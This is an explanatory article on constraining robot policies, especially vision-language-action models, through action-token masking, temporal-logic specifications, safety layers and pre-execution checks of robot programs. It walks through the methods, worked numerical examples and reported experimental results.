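# Building constraints into robot action generation: masking, program checks, projection and safety layers, and what limits them

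## What does it mean to build a constraint into a robot's choice of action?

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers used to write that function by hand, as separate modules for perception, planning and control. In a learned policy, a neural network replaces those modules and learns its behaviour from data. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are becoming the dominant kind of learned policy in general-purpose robotics. A VLA extends a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, to output robot actions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA in November.

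*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a VLA as a conditional probability distribution, p(a | o, l), which gives the probability of action a given the camera images and joint readings so far (o) and an instruction in words (l). Most VLAs learn this distribution by behaviour cloning, which raises the probability of the actions that human demonstrators took in recorded situations. That objective has no term for rules. If the demonstrators kept clear of fragile things, the policy will probably do so too, but nothing forces it to.

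Suppose a robot arm holding a cup must set it on a coaster without touching a wine glass that stands directly between the cup and the coaster. Building this constraint into the robot's choice of action means preventing the policy from outputting any command predicted to hit the glass, or using a module between the policy and the motors to keep such commands from reaching the motors. This can be done without changing the policy's parameters.

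### Three forms of action

How anyone can do this depends on the action interface, the form in which the policy states its actions. Three forms are in use.

Early VLAs output tokens, which are entries in a finite vocabulary like the word pieces of a language model. They usually divide the range of each motion coordinate into bins and assign a token to each bin. *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that a motion then takes one token per coordinate per time step, so eight steps of a seven-coordinate arm take 56 tokens. Newer tokenizers compress the whole motion first and use fewer tokens.

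Other systems write program lines or call ready-made skills, such as pick(cup) followed by place(cup, coaster). This interface is popular again. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes the rise of "agentic robotics", in which frontier AI agents write readable code for robots, as a theme of this November's Conference on Robot Learning.

Most recent VLAs output continuous commands. According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), they use diffusion or flow generators, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several passes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats the π0 model as the reference design. Each call of the policy usually produces an action chunk, which is a short sequence of commands. In the VLA presented in *Rho* (2026), for example, each command in a chunk is a vector of up to 32 numbers.

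Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, that the interface determines which interventions are available. A token vocabulary is a finite list, so a computer can go through it and remove entries. A program line has a name and arguments, so a checker can compare it with the functions that exist and with a record of what the gripper holds. But place(cup, coaster) does not specify a path, so checking that line cannot reveal that the elbow will sweep the glass off the table. A continuous command is not chosen from a finite list, so the natural approach is to correct its numbers or sample new ones.

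Tokens differ in how much of an action they specify. A token that means "x = 31 cm" can't be judged safe or unsafe until the other coordinates are known. In many navigation policies, though, one token is a complete movement. The policies used in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) move a wheeled robot 0.2 metres forward or back, or turn it by 30 or 6 degrees. A simple model can predict the result of each movement.

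### The admissible set and the ideal restricted policy

Software can already constrain a language model's output, for example to a valid data format, and checking the format requires only the tokens. A rule about a robot concerns the state of the world. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025), the first version of a masking method now named SafeDec, therefore concludes that checking such a rule requires a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and a candidate action.

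Given such a function, the admissible set A is the set of actions that the specification (the written rule) and the model together allow in the current state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict version, in which an action counts as verified only if every state it might lead to is safe and has at least one verified action available. The verified set must never contain an unsafe action, but it may leave out some safe ones because the check may reject harmless motions.

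The ideal restricted policy q keeps the original probabilities inside the admissible set and removes everything outside it:

q(a) = p(a) · 1[a ∈ A] / Z

The bracket equals 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if not. Z is the total probability that the original policy gave to allowed actions, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the policy gives 60% to the straight line through the glass, 20% to an arc over it, 10% to a detour in front of it and 10% to waiting. Only the straight line is forbidden, so Z is 0.4. Dividing by Z raises the arc to 50% and the detour and waiting to 25% each, so the arc is still twice as likely as the detour.

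The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. By this measure, q is the smallest change to the policy p that satisfies the rule with certainty. For any distribution r that stays inside the admissible set, D(r‖p) = D(r‖q) − log Z. The last term does not depend on r, and D(r‖q) is smallest, at zero, when r equals q. Yüksel and Aksaray reach the same formula for q by constrained optimisation. The size of the change is −log Z, which is about 0.9 in the example but would be 4.6 if only 1% of the policy's probability lay on allowed actions. A restriction that severe pushes the robot into behaviour that its training made rare. If Z is zero, the formula has no solution and the system needs a fallback.

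Applying the formula one step at a time can give a different result from applying it to whole action sequences. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* defines the ideal over whole sequences. Suppose the arm is equally likely to start left or right, and every continuation on the right clears the glass, but only one in ten on the left does. The ideal policy then starts left about 9% of the time. A step-by-step mask leaves it at 50%, because the first move to the left breaks no rule. Computing the ideal policy exactly requires summing over every possible future, so practical methods approximate it.

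### Masking, replacement, projection and down-weighting

Masking applies the formula directly by giving forbidden actions probability zero and rescaling the rest before the policy chooses. Rejection lets the policy choose first and discards a forbidden choice. If the system then redraws until it gets an allowed action, the outcome has the same distribution as masking but takes 1/Z draws on average, or two and a half in the example. If it instead substitutes a fixed fallback such as waiting, which is called replacement, the distribution changes. Projection swaps the forbidden action for the nearest allowed one, which requires a sensible measure of distance between actions. A safety layer, a module that corrects commands on their way to the robot, often uses projection. Soft down-weighting only makes forbidden actions less likely.

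The table shows the result of applying each operation to the invented numbers above, assuming that the arc over the glass is the allowed motion nearest to the straight line and that down-weighting divides the forbidden option's weight by ten.

| Motion | Original | Masking | Replacement by waiting | Projection | Down-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the glass | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
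| Arc over the glass | 20% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 43% |
| Detour in front | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| Wait | 10% | 25% | 70% | 10% | 22% |

With replacement, this arm mostly waits. Projection keeps it moving, but Krasowski and colleagues point out that it concentrates probability on the boundary of the allowed set. The cup would then pass the glass at exactly the minimum permitted distance, where a small error in the model does the most harm. Down-weighting leaves a 13% chance of the collision course. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* still offers a soft variant, because the dynamics model may be wrong and an action that looks slightly unsafe may be fine. That trade is reasonable for a preference about carpets but poor for protecting a wine glass.

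All of these differ from training a policy to prefer safe actions, for example by penalising collisions or rewarding behaviour that people favour. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that such training has the advantage of needing no explicit model of the robot or its surroundings. However, it produces only a tendency to act safely. Kim and colleagues conclude that preference training can steer a policy away from unsafe behaviour but does not exclude unsafe candidates by construction.

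Stating a constraint in words is less effective than also enforcing it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) compares AI agents that receive a constraint only as text with the same agents under enforced checks. With GPT-6 Astra as the planner, the checks raised task success by 31.2 percentage points and the score for respecting the constraint by 57.5. Enforcement can also be combined with safety training. In *SafeDec*, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues added their decoding constraint to navigation policies that already had safety training, and the measured safety cost fell substantially further.

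### Writing the rule down

A computer needs the rule stated unambiguously, and most work in this field uses temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing order and time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines statements that are true or false at each moment with a few operators: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The sign ¬ means "not". In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) reduced 245 requirements from the robotics literature to 22 reusable patterns, which covered 1,154 of the 1,251 existing formal specifications they collected. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) still draws on that catalogue. Three of the patterns are enough to express the cup example.

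A constraint can require the robot to *always avoid a region*. Let N mean that some part of the arm or cup is inside a zone around the glass. The rule is G ¬N, which means that N is false at every moment.

The rule "avoid B until A has been visited" is written ¬B U A. For example, B could be the space over the coaster and A a raised waypoint that gives the arm a clear approach. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses the same form for skill calls, as in "don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge". The standard "until" also requires A to happen eventually, so an arm that never moves breaks the rule. A weaker "until" drops that requirement. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) uses the weaker one for a robot that must keep trying to reconnect after losing its signal, since reconnection may never succeed.

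Once the arm has put the cup down and withdrawn, a "never return after leaving" constraint stops it from coming back and knocking the cup over. The constraint is written G((B ∧ X ¬B) → X G ¬B), which means that whenever the arm is in B and outside it one step later, it stays outside from then on.

The last two rules make the admissible set depend on what has already happened. The same movement over the coaster is forbidden before the arm reaches the waypoint, allowed after it, and forbidden again once the arm has withdrawn. Yang and colleagues therefore track progress with an automaton, a small set of stages in which events trigger the move from one stage to the next.

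Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and deadlines. The first rule becomes G[0,T] (d > 5 cm), where d is the distance to the glass and T is the length of the task. STL also gives each path a robustness score, which measures how well the path satisfies the rule. For an "always" rule, the score is the worst margin along the path, so a closest approach of 8 cm scores +3 and one of 2 cm scores −3. When several rules apply together, the overall score is the lowest of their scores. Deadlines make checking harder because a rule such as "reach the charger within 60 steps" can become impossible to satisfy long before the sixtieth step, and a one-step prediction won't detect this.

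Such rules can work on arms as well as wheeled robots. In *STeP*, Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026) used STL for tabletop manipulation and reached 80% safe success across 49 combinations of task and constraint. Safe success means that the robot finished the task without breaking the constraint.

### The chain behind a guarantee

Papers on these methods often prove that the robot will satisfy its specification. For that guarantee to hold on a physical robot, five things have to be right.

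1. **Specification.** The written rule must capture what people meant. A rule about the gripper alone leaves the cup in its grasp free to hit the glass.
2. **State estimate.** If the camera places the glass three centimetres to the left of where it stands, a flawless check protects a patch of empty table.
3. **Dynamics model.** The model must predict correctly where each command will take the arm and whatever it carries.
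4. **Enforcement at the interface.** The check must cover every command that reaches the motors. Checking only the first command of a chunk leaves the rest free.
5. **Physical execution.** The arm must do what the command specifies. A joint can lag, and a wet cup can slip.

The theorems assume much of this. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* proves constraint satisfaction "modulo dynamics". Yüksel and Aksaray assume that the real robot moves exactly as the model predicts, and their method met its rule in all 200 simulated runs of each configuration. Yang and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of which statements are true and of what each action changes. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), which attaches a safety layer to a general-purpose policy, requires explicit constraints, a model of the robot and access to its state. The papers state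 these assumptions openly, but the proofs don't cover whether they hold, which is the hard part of the problem.

Kim and colleagues likewise write that, for the whole family of methods, safety coverage is "strictly bounded" by the accuracy of the modelled rules, the system interface and the quality of the specification. A strong link does not make up for a weak one. If each of the five links held in 99 runs out of 100, and failures were independent, all five would hold in about 95.

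## How can forbidden action tokens be masked?

Robotics took masking from language models, where it keeps the output in a required format. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a number called a logit for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a program sets a token's logit to minus infinity, the logit's exponential becomes zero, so the model cannot output that token. For a single choice, this gives exactly the ideal restricted policy if the program forbids the right tokens.

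### A mask for well-formed commands

*VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a mask to a vision-language model that writes robot commands as ordinary text. Each command is one line with four fields: a flag for whether the task is complete, a direction and distance for the gripper, a rotation axis and angle, and the desired gripper opening. Every number except the flag needs a sign and exactly two decimal places.

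A finite-state machine reads the line character by character. Before the model chooses each token, the program masks every token containing a character that the machine cannot accept at that point. After "+0.4", for example, the next token must begin with a digit. The model can end the line only after the second decimal digit of the last number.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the mask raised a small fine-tuned model's success rate from 72.7% to 83.3%. The rate rose in all four groups of tasks, by 6 to 15 percentage points.

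But the grammar has no information about the scene. A line that moves the gripper 6 cm into a wine glass has the same form as one that moves it 6 cm away. The grammar even accepts a negative distance, or one of a hundred metres, because Yi and colleagues leave limits on distance to the prompt. Similarly, *JevSpawn* (2026), a paper on language models, notes that valid structure alone does not make a prediction accurate.

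### SafeDec's hard mask

A mask for a physical rule needs a prediction where the text mask uses a grammar. Kapoor and colleagues built SafeDec for navigation policies in which each token is a complete movement, so the vocabulary is a short list: move forward or back, step sideways, turn, end the episode. Their strict version, hard constrained decoding, goes through these steps at each decision:

1. The policy computes a logit for every action.
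2. A unicycle model predicts the state that each action would lead to. This model treats the robot as a point on the floor with a heading. A forward step of length d from position (x, z) with heading θ leads to (x + d cos θ, z + d sin θ), and a turn changes only θ.
3. A program adds the predicted state to the path so far and checks the result against the STL rule.
4. If the extended path breaks the rule, the program sets that action's logit to minus infinity.
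5. Softmax turns the remaining logits into probabilities, and the system samples an action.

Step 3 uses the whole path because some rules depend on what the robot has already done. The check takes only about ten microseconds per time step.

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for a step forward, 1.0 for a step left, 0.5 for a step right and −1.0 for stopping. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 61%, 22%, 14% and 3%. If the forward step would enter a forbidden region, the mask removes it and the others rise to 57%, 35% and 8%, so left is still 1.65 times as likely as right.

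If the robot's actual motion differs from the prediction, it can enter a region it should always avoid. Every extension of its path then contains a violation, so the formula in step 4 rules out every action, including the one that leads back out. An implementation needs a separate rule for this case.

### The robustness score and the soft version

SafeDec's other version, robustness constrained decoding, replaces the yes-or-no check with the robustness score, which is the worst margin for an "always" rule and the lowest score for rules joined by "and". The other operators work as follows:

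- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "Or" takes the higher of two scores.
- "Eventually" takes the highest score in the time window.
- For "A until B", each moment in the window gets the lower of two numbers: B's score at that moment and A's worst score up to then. The result is the highest of these values.

Suppose a robot must always stay in the kitchen or the hall. It is now 0.4 metres inside the kitchen and 1.5 metres outside the hall, so the two conditions score 0.4 and −1.5, and "or" takes the higher score, 0.4. "Always" takes the lowest score along the path, so if the robot earlier came within 0.1 metres of leaving the permitted area, the whole path scores 0.1.

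Soft decoding turns the robustness r of each candidate action into a weight w, and adds a multiple of that weight to the logit:

w(i) = exp(α · r(i))

new z(i) = z(i) + β · w(i)

The parameter α sets how sharply the weight responds to robustness, and β sets how much the weight counts relative to the policy's own preference. The table continues the example with α = 1 and invented robustness scores for the predicted next positions.

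| Action | Logit | Robustness | Original | Hard mask | Soft, β = 1 | Soft, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2.0 | −0.2 | 61% | 0% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Left | 1.0 | 0.3 | 22% | 57% | 28% | 8% |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 92% |
| Stop | −1.0 | 0.1 | 3% | 8% | 3% | 0.1% |

With β = 1, the forbidden forward step remains the most likely action. Its weight is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, which raises its logit to 2.82. The step right has a weight of 1.65, but that raises its logit only to 2.15. With β = 10, the forward step is almost never chosen, but soft decoding now picks right nine times out of ten because right has the larger margin, even though the policy preferred left over right. The hard mask preserves the policy's relative preferences among the permitted actions.

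The exponential also limits the penalty. A weight cannot fall below zero, so a severe violation lowers an action's weight only a little more than a mild one. With α and β at 1, the forward step would keep a probability of about 27% however far it led into the forbidden region. Raising β increases the penalty, but Kapoor and colleagues found that the best value depends on the policy. For a policy called PoliFormer, rule satisfaction and task success both improved up to β = 10. Above that, satisfaction kept improving but success fell. For another, called Flare, higher values raised satisfaction and lowered success throughout.

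SafeDec's formula scores the whole path, which creates another difficulty for "always" rules. Once a robot has passed 5 cm from a forbidden region, no later action can score above 5 cm. All actions that keep the robot more than 5 cm away then get the same weight, so the formula no longer favours the safer ones.

### What the restriction cost in experiments

Kapoor and colleagues tested both versions with PoliFormer, Flare and a third policy, SPOC, in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors. They gave the robot instructions such as "find the sofa" and placed random regions on the floor. Three of the four rules follow the patterns from the cup example, and the one about order uses the weaker "until". The fourth, called a geofence, requires the robot to stay inside permitted regions.

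The comparison included the unconstrained policies and a Simplex-style filter. Simplex is an established design in which a simple backup controller takes over from a complex one. When the policy chose an action that would break the rule, the filter substituted a default such as turning in place. The table shows the percentage of episodes that satisfied the rule, then the percentage in which the robot completed its task. Each figure is the average of the three policies, with 200 episodes per policy.

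| Rule | No constraint | Filter | Hard mask | Soft decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid regions | 74.8 / 82.3 | 100 / 75.3 | 100 / 77.3 | 87.8 / 80.7 |
| Avoid until visited | 73.0 / 80.7 | 100 / 68.8 | 100 / 72.0 | 91.7 / 77.5 |
| Never return | 82.7 / 79.8 | 100 / 69.7 | 100 / 72.3 | 95.3 / 77.2 |
| Stay inside | 73.0 / 81.3 | 100 / 68.7 | 100 / 72.2 | 87.0 / 76.3 |

With the hard mask, the robot satisfied the rule in every episode, as one would expect in a simulator where the program has the exact coordinates of the regions and the robot moves almost as the unicycle model predicts. Small random errors in the motion lowered satisfaction only slightly. The mask also reduced task success by between 1 and 13.5 points, depending on the policy and the rule, with an average drop of 7.6 points.

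The hard mask raised success by 0.5 to 5 points over the filter. (The paper's summary gives a maximum of 3, but its tables contain two gains of 5.) With 200 episodes, a 5-point gap in a single comparison could be chance, but the hard mask was ahead in all twelve comparisons, so the advantage is probably real. The mask does better because it replaces a forbidden action with one drawn from the policy's remaining preferences, whereas the filter turns the robot in place. Rejecting forbidden actions and redrawing would have done as well as the mask, so the advantage doesn't depend on blocking them before the choice.

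Soft decoding preserved more task success than the hard mask. Its effect ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 9.5, with an average loss of about 3, but it left violations in 4% to 20% of episodes. The paper does not report how often episodes completed the task without a violation, which is needed to compare the two methods. With SPOC and the avoidance rule, 93% of softly decoded episodes satisfied the rule and 76% completed the task, so between 69% and 76% did both. The hard mask completed the task without violations in 72.5% of episodes, so soft decoding could be better or worse.

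Another group, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), reported less favourable results in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. They adapted soft decoding to Safety-CHORES, a simulated benchmark in which mobile robots find, pick up and fetch objects, and took the best-scoring candidate instead of sampling. Across six combinations of task and policy, this cut the safety cost, a running total of penalties for unsafe events, by 36% to 88%, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points. On fetching with a policy that had no safety training, success fell from 48.8% to 30.8%. Episodes also became 4 to 38 steps shorter, so the safety cost may have fallen partly because robots stopped before they could do harm. The small losses in the SafeDec experiments therefore may not carry over to robots that handle objects.

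### Rules with deadlines

SafeDec checks one step ahead. This is enough for rules that a robot breaks at an identifiable moment, such as a ban on entering a region, but not for deadlines. Yüksel and Aksaray therefore judge each candidate action by a complete predicted future.

One masking method first prepares a second policy designed only to satisfy the rule. At each decision, a program simulates the robot performing each candidate action separately and then following the second policy until the deadline. The program keeps the action if the resulting path has positive robustness and masks it otherwise.

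Suppose the robot faces a charger 8 metres away, with a clear path and steps of 0.2 metres, so it needs 40 steps. With 45 steps left before the deadline, it still has time to turn aside or back up. With 41 left, a step back would leave it 41 steps from the charger with only 40 remaining. A turn would also use too many steps, because the robot would have to turn back, so the mask permits only the step forward.

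This works for rules that combine several requirements. In one demonstration, the experimenters told Flare to "find an alarm clock" in a house with one clock in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. Without a constraint, the robot went straight to the bedroom. They then imposed this rule:

F[0,150] G[0,10] (Charger) ∧ G[0,160] ¬(Bedroom)

One rule required the robot to reach the charger within 150 steps, stay there for ten steps, and keep out of the bedroom for the first 160. The robot docked, then found the clock in the bathroom. A different rule, used with the same policy and instruction, barred the robot from the bathroom and required it to look at the stove before docking. The robot went to the stove, then to the charger, and found the clock in the bedroom.

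The proof that the robot satisfies the rule assumes that the second policy can satisfy it from the starting point. The second policy's first action then passes the check. After any action that passes, the second policy can still satisfy the rule, so its next action passes too. The mask therefore always leaves at least one action, as long as the robot moves as predicted. If the robot moves differently and the mask leaves no action, the system hands control to the second policy.

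In their main test, the instruction was "find a laptop", and the rule required the robot to visit three regions in any order within 180 steps and to avoid two others. The masked policies met this rule in every run, and the unmodified ones never did. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop. Yüksel and Aksaray produced the second policy using TGPO and funnel-based training, two methods of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards.

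| Policy | No constraint | Masked, funnel-based second policy | Masked, TGPO second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| Flare | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC, which learned only by imitating shortest paths, lost the most. Policies trained that way tend to struggle in places their demonstrations did not cover. PoliFormer and Flare, which also learned by reinforcement learning, coped better with the detours.

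The choice of second policy also mattered. The mask removes an action if the second policy cannot satisfy the rule afterwards, even if a better controller could. A weak second policy therefore makes the mask stricter than the rule requires. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that this explains the larger losses with TGPO.

Planning to the deadline takes more computation than SafeDec's check. With six possible movements and 180 steps, the first decision requires about a thousand predicted steps instead of six. In these experiments, the second policy also had to learn the rule on a map of the house before the robot could start, whereas SafeDec needs only a new formula. The success figures come from a single house layout, so they are stronger evidence that the method can work than of its usual effect on success.

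### When one token is not one action

In both methods, a program can list every possible action and predict its result. This is rarely possible with arm policies. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a widely used VLA that divides each coordinate into 256 bins. According to *SCALE* (2026), the model outputs seven tokens per time step, in the order x, y, z, roll, pitch, yaw and gripper. This gives 256^7, or about 72 quadrillion, possible actions. A program can check all 256 options for one coordinate, but not every combination.

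A rule that keeps the gripper above the table suits this format, because a program can mask every value of the z token that is too low. With a rule about avoiding a wine glass, the program cannot judge x or y alone, so it can only restrict z, after x and y are fixed. If the policy chose x as part of a low path, it may give the permitted heights almost no probability. The rotation tokens come after z, so a tilt can swing the cup into the glass even after the position has passed its check.

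The order of the tokens can also help. In the text format of Yi and colleagues, the direction of a movement comes before its distance. Given the distance to the glass in that direction, a program could cap the movement as the model generates the digits. Their grammar doesn't include this limit.

Compressed tokens are harder to mask. *FAST* (2025) presents a tokenizer that works on a whole action chunk. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each coordinate, which expresses the movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, and rounds the size of each wave, called its coefficient, to a whole number. It then lists the coefficients, starting with the slowest waves of all coordinates, and merges common sequences of numbers into single tokens. Changing one coefficient can shift the arm at every moment of the chunk, and no token stands for a position or a time, so a program cannot check whether the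 path hits the glass until the policy has finished the sequence.

Some FAST sequences do not decode into a movement. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, explain that each token stands for a certain number of coefficients, and that the total must exactly match the number the chunk needs. A chunk of four time steps for a seven-coordinate arm needs 28 coefficients. If the total is wrong, π0-FAST, a VLA that uses this tokenizer, by default outputs an action computed from dataset statistics.

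They solve this with another mask, which uses a precomputed table of the coefficient totals the policy can still reach with its remaining tokens. If the tokens so far cover 20 of the 28 coefficients and the length limit allows one more token, the mask keeps only tokens that stand for exactly eight coefficients. Every sequence then decodes successfully and within a fixed time. The table can be computed in advance because each token always stands for the same number of coefficients. A similar table for collisions would have to be recomputed whenever someone moved the glass.

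With such tokens, the practical way to enforce a safety rule is to let the policy finish several chunks, decode them and reject those that break the rule. This need not be slow, since Lee and colleagues found that generating four sequences of 11 tokens at once, instead of one, added only about 7 milliseconds. They used the extra sequences to pick the most probable movement, but a safety check could use them too. If all four sequences failed the check, the robot would need a fallback.

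Newer tokenizers may make masking easier. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes one called OAT, whose tokens can always be decoded into actions and are ordered from coarse to fine. A program might be able to check the rough path after the first few tokens, although later tokens could still shift it towards the glass.

Token masking doesn't work for diffusion and flow policies because they generate action chunks without action tokens (*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, 2026).

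## How are robot programs checked before they run?

When a check rejects a line of robot code, it gives a reason, such as a missing skill or a full gripper, which the policy can use to write a better line. Masking a token doesn't provide a reason.

### Policies that write code

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language and vision-language models write robot programs. These programs call functions that engineers provide. Some functions do an entire job, such as stacking objects in order, while others only compute the joint angles that put the gripper at a given point. Across seven manipulation tasks, success fell steadily as small functions replaced the large ones, and no model matched human experts in a single attempt.

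Newer systems have surpassed that result. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) presents AMP1, in which a general-purpose model writes code for a motion, looks at the result and then writes more. AMP1 succeeded in all 700 simulated episodes of the same seven tasks, compared with 82.6% for programs that experts had written and debugged. It has no functions for grasping or placing, and the stronger models did best without such functions.

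Robot programs are harder to check when they command coordinates directly instead of calling named skills. An engineer can record that the skill pick(cup) requires an empty gripper, but a command to move the gripper to certain coordinates has no such condition attached, so a checker can test only the geometry of the motion. Most of the methods below assume named skills.

### Five checks on a short program

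A full set of checks goes through these steps:

1. **Syntax.** The text must parse as a valid program.
2. **Functions.** The robot's interface must contain every function that the program calls.
3. **Arguments.** Each call must supply the right number and type of values, within the permitted range.
4. **Preconditions.** The situation just before each call must allow that action.
5. **Rules.** The whole plan must satisfy the specification.

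Checking a program's syntax, functions and arguments requires only its text and the robot's documentation. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) lists 29 checks that run on generated control code without executing it, including checks for forbidden imports, unguarded divisions and outputs outside the permitted range.

Such faults are common in specialised languages. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, had a language model write programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots. All five initial programs were structurally complete, but only one passed a check of its content. Typical errors were calling instructions that don't exist, such as DIRead, and treating the CTime function as if it returned a number. The researchers then added extracts from the manual and working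 examples to the prompt. All 21 new programs were structurally valid, but a review of ten of them flagged four for faults such as missing tools and excessive speed.

Checking preconditions and rules also requires a symbolic state, which is a list of facts about the scene. Suppose the arm from the cup example has two skills, pick(object) and place(object, surface). Its symbolic state records that the gripper holds a sponge, the cup is on the table and the coaster is clear. The rule is that nothing may touch the wine glass. The policy writes three lines:

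| Line | Functions | Arguments | Preconditions | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scan(table) | Fails: no such function | – | – | – |
| pick(cup) | Passes | Passes | Fails: the gripper holds a sponge | – |
| place(cup, coaster) | Passes | Passes | Passes after the repair | Passes |

The policy repairs the program by deleting the first line and putting the sponge on a tray before it picks up the cup. The last line then passes every check, but the arm still knocks the glass off the table.

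The camera had missed the glass, so the symbolic state did not include it. Checkers of this kind usually treat an unlisted fact as false, so "the cup is touching the glass" counted as false throughout. Adding the glass to the list of objects would not be enough, because place(cup, coaster) still specifies no path. The skill also needs a precondition that the path is clear, which a program must check using geometry that includes the glass.

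### Assertions in ProgPrompt

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) formats the prompt like the start of a Python file that imports the robot's available actions, lists the objects in the scene and gives a few example programs. A language model then continues the file. This format makes the model less likely to call functions that don't exist, but it can still do so.

The examples also teach the model to write assertions, which are conditions that the program tests as it runs, each with a recovery step. The program for putting salmon in a microwave goes as follows:

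1. A comment states the first subgoal, to pick up the salmon.
2. An assertion tests whether the robot is close to the salmon. If not, the robot runs find(salmon).
3. The robot runs grab(salmon).
4. A second comment states the next subgoal, to put the salmon in the microwave.
5. An assertion tests whether the salmon is in the robot's hands. If not, the robot finds and grabs it again.
6. Another tests whether the robot is close to the microwave. If not, the robot looks for it.
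7. A last one tests whether the microwave is open. If not, the robot opens it.
8. The robot runs putin(salmon, microwave).

If the microwave is closed, step 7 fixes the problem before step 8 can fail. But the program doesn't test whether the fix worked. The model also writes its own assertions, so the program doesn't test any condition the model overlooks. Singh and colleagues describe a robot that finds an object inside a cabinet and tries to grab it without opening the door.

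The method was tested on ten tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with five runs per task. With GPT-3, 84% of the planned actions were executable, but only 34% of runs completed the task. Removing the assertions from the examples lowered the success rate to 28% and barely changed executability.

The gap between the two measures is clearest in single tasks, where a plan can consist entirely of executable actions and still fail. Every action in the plans for "make toast" was executable, but every attempt failed. "Microwave salmon" also failed every time, although all five attempts to put salmon in the fridge succeeded. Strict scoring explains some of these failures, since the test accepted only one final state per task.

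Singh and colleagues left the assertions out of their tests on a real arm because they couldn't track the state of the scene reliably. Seven of nine trials succeeded. In one failure, the model misidentified a soup can as a bottle, although every call it made was valid.

### Pruning plan steps with temporal logic

A rule about order depends on what the robot has already done, so an assertion that tests a single moment is not enough to check it. Yang and colleagues' Safety Chip module uses an automaton to track a plan as a language model writes it. For each proposed step, a program works out which facts the step would change and moves the automaton to the corresponding state. The module rejects the step if no continuation from that state could satisfy all the rules, and it lets the model stop only if the rules are already satisfied.

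In one example, a robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The model first proposes walking to the bedside table, where the book is. The program rejects this because one rule requires the robot to visit the bookshelf first. It later rejects picking up the book because the robot has not yet turned on the coffee machine. Once the book is on the shelf, the model proposes ending the task, and the program rejects this too. Stopping breaks no prohibition, but the rules also require the robot to visit the television and put the mail on the office table once it has shelved the book.

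Yang and colleagues argue that removing a disallowed step is not enough, because this doesn't change what the model is likely to generate, and it will probably propose something similar. They therefore add an explanation of the violation to the prompt. A language model writes the explanation, but only the automaton determines whether a step is allowed.

The table shows results on 20 VirtualHome tasks with one to five rules each. The first figure is the percentage of runs that obeyed the rules, and the second is the percentage that completed the task. In the rows marked "reviewed", experts had reviewed the wording or formulas of the rules.

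| GPT-4 agent | Rules about the order of rooms | Varied household rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 38 / 90 | 30 / 94 |
| Rules in the prompt, reviewed | 54 / 100 | 62 / 96 |
| Safety Chip | 84 / 76 | 94 / 88 |
| Safety Chip, reviewed | 100 / 98 | 100 / 98 |

Every run with reviewed formulas was safe, so 98% is also the rate of safe success. Without review, errors in translating the rules into logic lowered both figures. The tasks were otherwise easy, because each prompt included an example with the correct sequence of actions.

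The Safety Chip's advantage grew with the number of rules. On a four-legged Spot robot with up to ten rules, it again obeyed all of them. An agent with the rules in its prompt obeyed them in 34% of runs, and an agent that wrote code obeyed them in 55%. With more than five rules, those rates fell to 0% and 40%.

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues) changes the model's probabilities instead of its prompt. In the paper's example, the model is choosing the next landmark to visit and gives A a probability of 75%, B 19% and D 4%, but the rules require visiting B before A. The model picks A, which according to the automaton can never lead to a valid plan. SELP then masks A, which raises B to 76% and D to 16%, and the model picks again. SELP therefore only has to check the options the model picks.

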